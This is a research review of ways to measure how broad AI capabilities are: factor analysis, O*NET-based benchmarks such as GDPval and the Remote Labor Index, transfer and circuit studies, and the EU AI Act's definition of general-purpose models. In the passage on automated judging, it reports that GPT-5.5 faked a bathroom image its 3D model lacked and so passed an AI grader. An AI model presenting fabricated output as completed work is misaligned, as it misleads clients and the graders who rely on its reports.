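Group A has a perfect general factor, although every model fails every test. In group B the three skills are unrelated, so there is no general factor, yet every model passes every test. Adding 75 points to each score in group A would raise its breadth from zero to 100% without changing the factor analysis.

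Factors can't replace task categories in a measure of breadth. Zhu's 12 benchmarks yield only one factor, so if each factor counted as a category, every model's breadth would be either 0% or 100%. A single factor means that the tests rank models in roughly the same order, but translating and sorting are still different tasks, and a model that can do one may be unable to do the other.

The ECI keeps some of the missing information because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty. Rearranging its formula gives the capability a model needs to meet a given competence bar. For a bar of 70%, that is D + 0.85 ÷ α, or about 2.28 on the imaginary benchmark above. GPT-5 would pass comfortably, while Claude Opus 4, at 2.26, would just miss. Repeating this for every benchmark would give an estimate of breadth, but the estimate would cover only the listed benchmarks and ignore each model's particular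 strengths and weaknesses.

Factor analysis also misses weaknesses that all models share, just as it misses abilities that nearly all people share. If every model in a sample scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the sample could still show a very strong general factor.

Haznitrama and colleagues found less extreme gaps when they adapted three psychological tests for ten models. In one test, a model has to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already shown to be empty. When the boxes appeared only as images, the models' scores ranged from 0 to 1, while 11 people mostly scored near the top. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received a written description. Scores on another test, of visual patterns, correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate,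 and the three tests combined correlated at 0.86 with that average, but a model's general score was still a poor guide to some fairly simple tasks.

How well a general factor predicts performance on untested tasks depends on what causes it. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but developers work on many of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A high general score would be good evidence about an unfamiliar task in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would mainly reflect which tasks developers had chosen to work on.

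Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models equally outstanding at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for it, although such data might improve performance on other tasks too. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they could not have been trained on, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

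## Job tasks: measuring breadth by occupation

Benchmarks and lists of mental abilities both depend on what researchers think is worth testing. Another approach is to list the tasks that employers and clients already pay people to do. Researchers can then weight these tasks by wages or prices, so a model gets more credit for work that people pay more for.

### O\*NET's list of tasks

The usual starting point is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,796 rows in release 29.3. Each row pairs an occupation with one task and records how many people answered questions about that task. For example, one task for human factors engineers is collecting data by watching people work or witnessing tests, and 20 people had answered questions about it by August 2024.

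Under the procedure O\*NET described in 2008, each sampled employee or member of a professional association fills in one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or the setting of the work. All three also have a section on the tasks of that person's own occupation. O\*NET uses these answers to rate each task's relevance, importance and frequency.

Above the tasks are three levels of broader activities. Uuk and colleagues give about 300 intermediate activities, and Singulariki's *What work is made of*, a private website built on the database, counts 2,083 detailed ones. The counts come from different releases, so the last column is approximate:

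| Level | Entries | Task statements per entry |
|---|---|---|
| General work activities | 41 | 458 |
| Intermediate work activities | About 300 | 63 |
| Detailed work activities | 2,083 | 9 |
| Task statements | 18,796 | 1 |

Practical needs influenced how finely the O\*NET database divides work. According to O\*NET documents, Labor Department staff in 2002 wanted descriptions more detailed than the general activities but less detailed than the tasks, for uses such as résumé-writing tools. That level of detail may not suit someone counting what a model can do.

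The task statements overlap. Uuk and colleagues, who considered the database as a possible official list for European regulators, point out that it lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. A model that gives sound economic advice would get credit twice. Identical tasks also appear under different jobs. The database lists identifying security weaknesses with penetration tests under both information security engineers and penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find their flaws. An evaluator would count that task twice by counting rows but only once by counting distinct sentences.

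### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used the database to build *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work. They started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), including manufacturing, healthcare, finance and government. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

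GPT-4o labeled every task as digital or not. Each task's score was the average of its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, after all three were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An occupation counted as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total score. For example, a job with two digital tasks that score 0.5 and 0.4 and one physical task that scores 0.9 has a digital share of 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 50%. It doesn't qualify, even though two of its three tasks are digital.

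Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task asks an account manager at a medical equipment company to prepare a quote for a client, using a price list and international health standards. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five per occupation. The paper reports that a professional needs a median of five hours for a task in this subset, but it gives the average as about seven hours in one place and nine and a half in another.

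The share of the economy's work that the subset covers depends on which level of the database is used to measure it. The 220 tasks involve 26 of the 41 general activities (63%) but only 208 of 1,470 task statements (14%). The 1,470 are presumably the statements for the 44 chosen occupations. The subset covers about 1% of all 18,796 statements.

### How experts compared the work

Graders from the same occupation saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked them. Each comparison took more than an hour. The team ran every model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, so each model had nine comparisons per task. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. When two experts judged the same work, they agreed 71% of the time on average, counting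 it as half agreement if only one of them called a tie.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first test. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's, compared with 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. Models did better on short tasks than on long ones, and the best came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade.

Matching a professional is a demanding bar, because work can be weaker than a professional's and still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of its work was unusable. Counting all usable work would raise its score from about 39% to about 82%.

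Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether a professional would save time by trying the model first. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person, but after checking and repairs the gain was only 12%. With GPT-4o, which failed more often, the professional would have been slower than working alone.

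### GDPval in 2026

Scores rose quickly after the first test. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported in Epoch AI's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74%, including 14% ties. The standard GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, including 21% ties. The gap between the two versions is 3 points if ties count as success and 10 points if they don't.

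In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had set a record on GDPval. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, a news aggregator, gives the score as 84.9%, although it gets the model's release date wrong. OpenAI published no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis, the testing company that publishes *Intelligence Benchmarking*, runs its own version, GDPval-AA, but leaves it out of its main index. Brand and Burnham described GDPval-AA in February as using an AI judge to compare models with one another, so its results don't show how any model compares with a person.

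These percentages average over all occupations, so they don't measure breadth. An evaluator could count the occupations in which a model wins or ties at least half the time, but five tasks per occupation are too few for a reliable count. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning or tying against the professional on any task in all 44 occupations, so its true breadth is 100%. If each task is judged once, the model has a 68% chance of winning or tying on at least three of the five tasks in each occupation, so it would appear to pass only about 30 of the 44.

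The tasks are also more self-contained than most office work, because the prompt contains all the necessary context and the model has one attempt and cannot ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested models on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 of them, mostly by buying finished work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

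Mazeika and colleagues used Upwork's 64 categories of work, rather than O\*NET, to measure the variety of their projects. They objected that even O\*NET's detailed activities include items as generic as "Retrieve information from electronic sources". A model could cover many such activities without being able to finish any particular job. They excluded Upwork categories that required physical labour, contact with the client or a long wait for results. The final set covers 23 categories.

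Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first test, in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 did so for four. Nearly half of all AI results were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about one in six had corrupted files.

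By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score at 15.8%, or 38 projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported that score as 16.1%. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Opus 4.8 was second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 was third with 6.3%. None of these models is its developer's newest.

Some of the increase may come from better testing conditions. Early agents typically had an hour and a budget of $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new set-up with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that critiques the work until it accepts it. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. But an earlier model, Opus 4.5, scored only 3.75% with some of these improvements, including extra time and software, which suggests the newer models are also much better at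 the work.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The same models look nearly as good as professionals on one benchmark and nearly useless on the other:

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 6.3% |

The reasoning settings and tools differed between the tests, but not by enough to explain gaps this large. The kind of work matters more. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and typically produce a document or spreadsheet. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly produce visual or audio work, such as a video, a building plan or a piece of music. Models are weaker at producing these, and they often can't operate the software well enough to check their own work.

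The selection of projects widens the gap. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. If the index had included 60 writing projects and Fable 5 had passed 51 of them, it would have scored 89 out of 300, or 30%, almost twice the published figure. Like a pass rate on BIG-Bench Hard, the automation rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all freelance work that models can do.

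The Center for AI Safety's July results weaken Brand and Burnham's suggestion that freelance projects are harder partly because they take people longer. Models succeeded no less often on projects that take people longer, and if anything slightly more often. They finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music. Length does seem to matter within GDPval, so its effect may depend on the kind of work.

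Neither benchmark can yet rely on an AI grader for its headline figure. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human decisions on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human graders passed. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, however, so it is more useful for comparing models than for measuring breadth.

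### What people use models for

Usage studies start from what people ask models to do. Two of the largest, Anthropic's Economic Index and OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, sort conversations using O\*NET. The first Economic Index report, in February 2025, used a language model to match millions of Claude conversations to the O\*NET task statements that described them best. In about 36% of occupations, the conversations covered at least a quarter of the tasks, but they covered at least three quarters in only about 4%.

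Use was also heavily concentrated in a few kinds of work. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of the conversations in the first report. In data from November 2025, Anthropic found more than 3,000 different tasks, about a sixth of those in the database, but the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations.

OpenAI's September 2025 study used automated classifiers to separate work from other uses and to sort messages by topic and O\*NET activity. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for about 4%. Programming's much larger share of Claude conversations probably reflects who uses each product more than what each model can do.

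For the same reason, these studies can't show how broad a model is. A task may be missing from the data because the model fails at it, because an employer forbids it, or because nobody has thought to ask. Tasks the model does badly can also appear, since a request for a contract review counts even if the review is wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage a lagging indicator, and note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

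The same caution applies to data on hiring. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. This is evidence of demand for people who work with AI, but it doesn't show that a model could complete the projects alone.

### What a list of jobs leaves out

An AI company can't easily tailor O\*NET to its own products, because the Labor Department maintains it for other purposes and anyone can check it. The link to pay also gives a clear reason for including a task, which BIG-bench's open call for submissions did not. But the company still chooses which part of the list to test. OpenAI's 60% rule excluded occupations that are mostly physical, such as plumbing, so GDPval scores don't measure how well a model could do that work.

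Pay is a poor guide to the value of some work. Looking after a parent at home doesn't count as an occupation, although an employed care worker may do the same things. ChatGPT's users mostly ask for help with matters outside their jobs, and a list of occupations covers these only where they resemble paid work. New kinds of work are also missing until someone adds them to the database and surveys the people who do them.

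*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, makes the opposite complaint, that benchmarks based on GDP or O\*NET cover too much. The firm expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and its benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection is reasonable for investors who want to know where AI will make money first, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of breadth because whole kinds of work are missing. The best model scores just 12%, which mainly shows that the remaining tasks are hard.

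A long list of occupations can also exaggerate how many different things a model can do. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. An account manager's quote, an investigator's report and a civil servant's reply about a pension all require reading files, looking up rules and writing a document. Zhu's finding that GDPval and three similar benchmarks formed no separate factor is consistent with this overlap, though it doesn't prove it. A developer who improves a model's handling of documents could raise its scores in dozens of occupations at once. An employer would be right to count the improvement in each job, even though the model may have gained only one ability.

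## Transfer and shared mechanisms: which tasks are distinct for the model itself

Occupations, school subjects and mental abilities are categories that people created for their own purposes. They may not match the boundaries between tasks for a language model, and dozens of office jobs may be much the same task for it. Researchers have looked for the model's own boundaries in two ways. They measure transfer, treating two tasks as close if training on one improves performance on the other. They also look for shared mechanisms, treating two tasks as the same if the same internal parts of the model do both.

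### Transfer between vision tasks

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), in *Taskonomy*, measured transfer among 26 vision tasks, such as finding edges, estimating depth and classifying scenes. They used 4 million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings. Every image had an answer for every task, so differences between the images could not explain the results. The method had four steps:

1. Train a separate network for each task. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns an image into a set of features, and the rest turns the features into an answer.
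2. Freeze the encoder from one task, the source, and train a small network to do another task, the target, using only the encoder's features. The small network gets 8 to 120 times less data than the original ones, so it does well only if the features already contain what it needs in an accessible form.
3. For each target, compare every pair of sources by counting the test images on which one gives a better result than the other.
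4. Convert these win rates into a score for each source, with the scores for each target adding up to 1.

For example, if source A beats source B on 80% of images, A wins four times as often as B, and their scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The experiment required about 3,000 small networks and 47,886 GPU hours.

These scores rank the sources but don't show whether even the best one is useful. A would score 0.8 even if both sources were nearly useless, as long as A was usually slightly better. Zamir and colleagues therefore also compared the transferred networks with networks they trained from scratch on the same small amount of data.

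Transfer also depended on direction. Features from a network that judged which way surfaces face were more useful for estimating depth than the reverse, even though surface direction is easy to calculate from depth. This asymmetry makes it awkward to define categories by transfer, because two tasks can't be the same in only one direction. Zamir and colleagues instead grouped tasks whose features helped with similar targets, which produced a tree with separate branches for two-dimensional, three-dimensional, geometric and semantic tasks. An evaluator could count the four branches or the individual tasks within them.

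The results hardly changed when Zamir and colleagues varied the networks and the amount of data. But they warned that the results were in principle specific to the models and data, and that the 26 tasks were defined by people. A follow-up, *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019), compared the trained networks' features directly and found that their similarity was meaningfully related to the transfer results. Transfer may therefore partly reflect similar internal features.

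### Which tasks count as unseen?

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as written instructions, in the hope that the model will then follow instructions for other tasks. To test this, researchers have to decide which tasks are new to the model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) groups 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis. Some earlier researchers had called a dataset unseen if the model had not trained on it. Wei and colleagues called it unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset in its cluster, so they tuned a separate copy of their 137-billion-parameter model for each cluster they tested. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt.

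When Wei and colleagues tested a model on inference, they left the paraphrase cluster out of its training as well as the inference cluster, because they thought the two were too similar. Inference tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and paraphrase tasks involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, introduced T0, a similar model with 11 billion parameters. They called the field's task categories "fuzzy" and grouped datasets mainly by format instead of by the skill required. They also tested inference as an unseen task, but they drew the line in a different place:

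| Related task | FLAN, when tested on inference | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether sentences are paraphrases | Left out as too similar | Included in training |
| Choosing the best ending for a passage | Included in training | Left out as possibly too similar |

By each team's standard, the other team's model had trained on a task closely related to the test task. T0 beat GPT-3 on every inference dataset, but whether it had learned a new kind of task or a variation on a familiar one depends on which team's task clusters one uses.

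The experiments don't show which of the two related tasks is closer to inference. Wei and colleagues found that adding task clusters to instruction tuning generally improved scores on unseen clusters, but they added the clusters in a fixed order, so they couldn't tell which added cluster helped with which unseen one. A model may also have seen examples of a task in pretraining, even if the task was left out of instruction tuning. Sanh and colleagues note that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, the same data used to train a model on question answering.

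The effect also varied with the model. Instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for the largest versions of FLAN but reduced it for versions with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Sanh and colleagues saw an improvement in a model with only 3 billion parameters, perhaps because they used a different kind of pretraining and more varied prompts.

### Transfer between reasoning skills

More recent studies measure transfer in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to the problems it attempts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects substantially improved mathematics, coding and science, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. Training on logic can still help with other tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), it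 raised scores on a set of cognition tasks by 13.3%. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, even though the model remained poor at the games.

Training on games may improve a model's algebra by bringing out ability it gained in pretraining, rather than by teaching a skill the two share. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier evidence that models improve at mathematics even with spurious rewards, which don't depend on getting the right answer. Mathematics is common in pretraining data, so almost any further training may have this effect. If so, a gain in algebra after training on games is weak evidence of how similar the two are.

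The order of training also matters. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone, while a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 2.5 points higher. The starting model can matter too. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code strengthened other kinds of reasoning in an instruction-tuned model but could hinder them in the base model.

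### Shared circuits

A language model's layers contain attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another, and blocks of artificial neurons called MLPs. A circuit is a set of these parts that together produce a particular behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the second, adapted from BIG-bench, the model reads a list of three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them.

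The researchers ran the model on pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers. They copied one head's output from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer. They then worked backwards to find the earlier heads that influenced the important ones. Among the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) belonged to both circuits. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide which word to copy.

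An intervention gave better evidence that the tasks share a method. GPT-2 Medium named the right colour 49.6% of the time. Four attention heads that suppress the wrong name in the first task did not suppress the wrong colours in this one. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

Only 4 of the 18 parts in a circuit for choosing a later year also appeared in the colour circuit, so the overlap was not simply a result of every task using the same heads. The overlap also depended on the model. In GPT-2 Large, the two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads. In the still larger GPT-2 XL they shared none of the top ten, although some heads did the same job in both tasks. An evaluator who compared parts would therefore count the two tasks as separate in GPT-2 XL, but one who compared what the parts do might not.

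### Do skills come in discrete units?

Counting would be easier if a model's knowledge came in separate pieces. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that it does. They called the pieces quanta, and assumed that a model has either learned a given one or not. Some are useful far more often than others. If the chance of needing the k-th most common one is proportional to k^−(α+1), and a model has learned the first n, then

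avoidable prediction error ∝ n^−α

Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from a series of real models. At that value, doubling the number of skills would reduce the avoidable error by only about 6%, so a small improvement in predicting text could come with a large increase in breadth.

To look for these units, the team took 10,000 words and word fragments that a model with 19 million parameters had predicted correctly. For each one, they calculated the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the prediction, and grouped the predictions with similar gradients. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. But the researchers had to choose the number of groups themselves, so the 400 in their main example is not an estimate of how many skills the model had.

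The group sizes gave the theory some support. They fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the margin of error was at least 0.2. Most individual predictions improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. This fits the theory if each prediction depends on several skills, but it also fits gradual learning. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that skills are discrete.

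Later researchers kept that assumption but changed the account of how models learn the units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) revised the predicted learning times with a "domino" model. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, added prerequisites. A network might learn to calculate x⁸ by first learning to square a number, then squaring three times in a row. In their experiments with artificial logic tasks, how often each task appeared in the training data affected whether networks learned the simpler skill first or went straight to the harder one. Two networks could therefore do the same task with different units. Minniti and colleagues also recovered possible units from a small model that writes numbers as English words, but they have not tested the method on a large language model.

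### Separate neurons, shared components

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for natural boundaries between tasks. The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, domains that correspond to separate networks in the human brain. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's top neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and 2.5% on tasks outside it.

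A clustering program largely recovered the four domains from the overlaps alone, and the pattern was similar in all six models. But Han and colleagues had chosen tasks to fit four domains, so the program was unlikely to find a fifth. Even within a domain, most of the top neurons differed from task to task, so the same data could support a count of four or 46. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

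Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the answer depends on which parts one examines. They compared six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each question, they found the circuit that mattered most, then checked how much of it recurred in at least half of the questions for that task. They also compared the damage from disabling a task's own recurring parts with the damage from disabling another task's:

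| Parts examined | Typical share of a circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own parts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Even unrelated tasks look nearly the same when we compare the attention heads and blocks the model uses for them. Comparing neurons clearly separates unrelated tasks, but it also separates many examples of a single task, so two addition problems might count as different tasks.

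The circuits found also depended heavily on the method used to find them. On a scale where 1 means identical, two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Li and Subramani argue that circuits can share parts because every task needs those parts, not because two tasks use the same procedure. Merullo and colleagues' comparison with the year task partly answers this objection for GPT-2 Medium.

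Even when two tasks use the same parts of a model, those parts can do different work. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models facts about which of three points were linked, then changed only the question, from whether a route existed through the middle point to whether there was a direct link. In one model, this more than doubled one attention head's influence on a later head. In two others, they edited the model's internal activity so that it read a different fact from the one in the written instruction, and the same heads then responded to different facts.

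### Choosing a cut-off

Transfer and shared parts are both matters of degree, so an evaluator still has to decide how similar two tasks must be to count as one. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two styles of prompt for the same task and found that, on average, 73% of the attention heads it associated with the task were the same for both. Merullo and colleagues found a higher overlap, 78%, between two different tasks. Although the models and measures differed, a cut-off of 75% would count the first task as two tasks and the other two as one.

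A fixed cut-off may not produce consistent categories either. Suppose task A uses parts 1 to 10 of a model, task B uses parts 4 to 13, and task C uses parts 7 to 16. A and B share 7 of the 13 parts they use between them, an overlap of 54%, and so do B and C. A and C share only 4 of 16, or 25%. With a cut-off of 50%, A counts as the same task as B, and B as the same task as C, but A and C count as different tasks.

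The number of distinct tasks also depends on whether one compares the particular parts of the model that each task uses or their general arrangement. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that six instruction-following tasks had a similar division of work between attention heads and neurons but shared few of their most important parts. They could therefore count as one task by general arrangement or six by particular parts.

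Task boundaries based on a model's own mechanisms are especially unsuitable for comparing it with its successor. Suppose an old model does three tasks with three separate mechanisms, and a new one does those three and a fourth with a single shared mechanism. The new model can do more, but the count falls from three to one. A list that people wrote would at least stay the same for both models. Outside researchers also can't examine the internals of closed frontier models, and the largest model in Han and colleagues' study dates from 2024.

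Transfer tests are more useful for checking a list of tasks than for writing one. A developer who claims that a model can do inference tasks without training on them could tune one copy with paraphrase data and another without it, then publish both copies' inference scores. Readers could then see how much the claim depends on treating paraphrase as a separate task.

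## The EU AI Act: a legal test of "a wide range of distinct tasks"

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models" and defines these models partly by the range of tasks they can do. Regulators therefore have to decide which companies' models fall under the law, although researchers can leave open where one task ends and another begins.

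### The definition and the duties

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It must also be something other developers can build into a variety of systems or applications. The definition applies however a provider releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Lawmakers did not say how many tasks make a wide range, when two tasks are distinct, or what score counts as competent.

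The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding by themselves, add some detail. Recital 97 treats generality and competence at a wide range of tasks as the most important features. Recital 98 gives the only number, a billion parameters. Models with at least that many that learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision "should be considered" general and competent. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

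The threshold of a billion parameters is low. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, so it would count as general and competent if its 40 gigabytes of training text qualified as a large amount of data. Yet its developers thought it was far from usable without further training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarize the duties. A provider must document the model for companies that build on it and, on request, for regulators. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models do not have to provide the documentation under certain conditions.

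Stricter rules apply to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattacks. The Commission can fine any provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

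### Four ways to recognise a general system

Uuk and colleagues looked for a workable test in June 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating. The draft definition of a general-purpose system was so loose that it might have covered linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In a survey of European start-ups, 45% said their systems were general-purpose under that draft, and another 13% weren't sure. Uuk and colleagues compared four approaches, which they called quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence.

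The quantity approach counts the distinct tasks a system could do. Nicolas Moës proposed in 2022 that a system should qualify if people could reasonably foresee it, without substantial modification, carrying out a broad range of tasks from an official EU list, for example at least ten. He meant this definition to be temporary and preferred a minimum score on a standard test of generality, run by a European benchmarking institute.

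A threshold of ten tasks means little without a specified list of tasks. Ten tasks make up about 5% of BIG-bench and 0.05% of the task statements in O\*NET, the US database of occupations. Another candidate list, which Uuk and colleagues took from the AI Index, has only seven broad categories, so no system could reach ten. They also noted that experts would have to keep updating any list as new tasks appeared, and that developers might use a fixed number to avoid scrutiny.

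The performance approach also considers how well a system does each task. A basic autocomplete program could in principle write the rest of a complex report, but badly. Regulators would have to choose metrics and agree on satisfactory scores for many tasks. They would also have to watch for developers who misrepresented their systems' abilities.

Adaptability is how easily a system takes on new tasks, for instance from a few examples in a prompt. Uuk and colleagues used the video game AI Dungeon to show why this matters. Its makers had customized GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that let them use the model's other abilities. But some systems without a fixed purpose can't adapt in this way, so a test of adaptability would miss them.

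Emergence refers to new abilities that appear as a system gets larger. This is the least practical basis for a law, because it isn't always possible to identify such systems in advance, and failing to observe a new ability doesn't show that a system is narrow. The final definition relies mainly on quantity ("a wide range") and performance ("competently"), so regulators have to deal with the problems of both.

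### Fourteen abilities cut to four

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, asked outside experts to help apply the definition. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) proposed testing a few broad abilities instead of counting tasks. The study carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

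They began with 14 abilities that earlier researchers had derived partly from CHC theory, and kept four:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression, or understanding and producing ideas in language or another form
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalizing from examples and instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

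This left out memory, planning, vision, hearing, communication, navigation, physical interaction, emotion and self-control, social understanding, and metacognition. Burden and colleagues wanted to limit the work for developers, and argued that a model can be general without having every ability. For example, it can do much demanding work without a body. They accept that other selections would be defensible. Under their choice of four, a model could have no long-term memory, as GPT-5 did on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, without this counting against it.

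Burden and colleagues also note that the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. A regulator could require competence in most of four domains or in a larger number of specific problems, and for any single model the two tests would give the same result if the numbers were set correctly. Across many models, though, the tests may disagree about which ones qualify, because models with the same domain average can fail on different problems.

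The evaluator first excludes any model that can't take instructions for a variety of tasks, which would remove AlphaZero's chess network. The remaining models take tests in a form they can handle, such as text or speech, and a model that can use several forms is credited with its best result. Burden and colleagues recommend the ADeLe questions and scoring, in which a model's score for an ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. The evaluator then combines the scores to reach a decision.

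### What "competently" could mean

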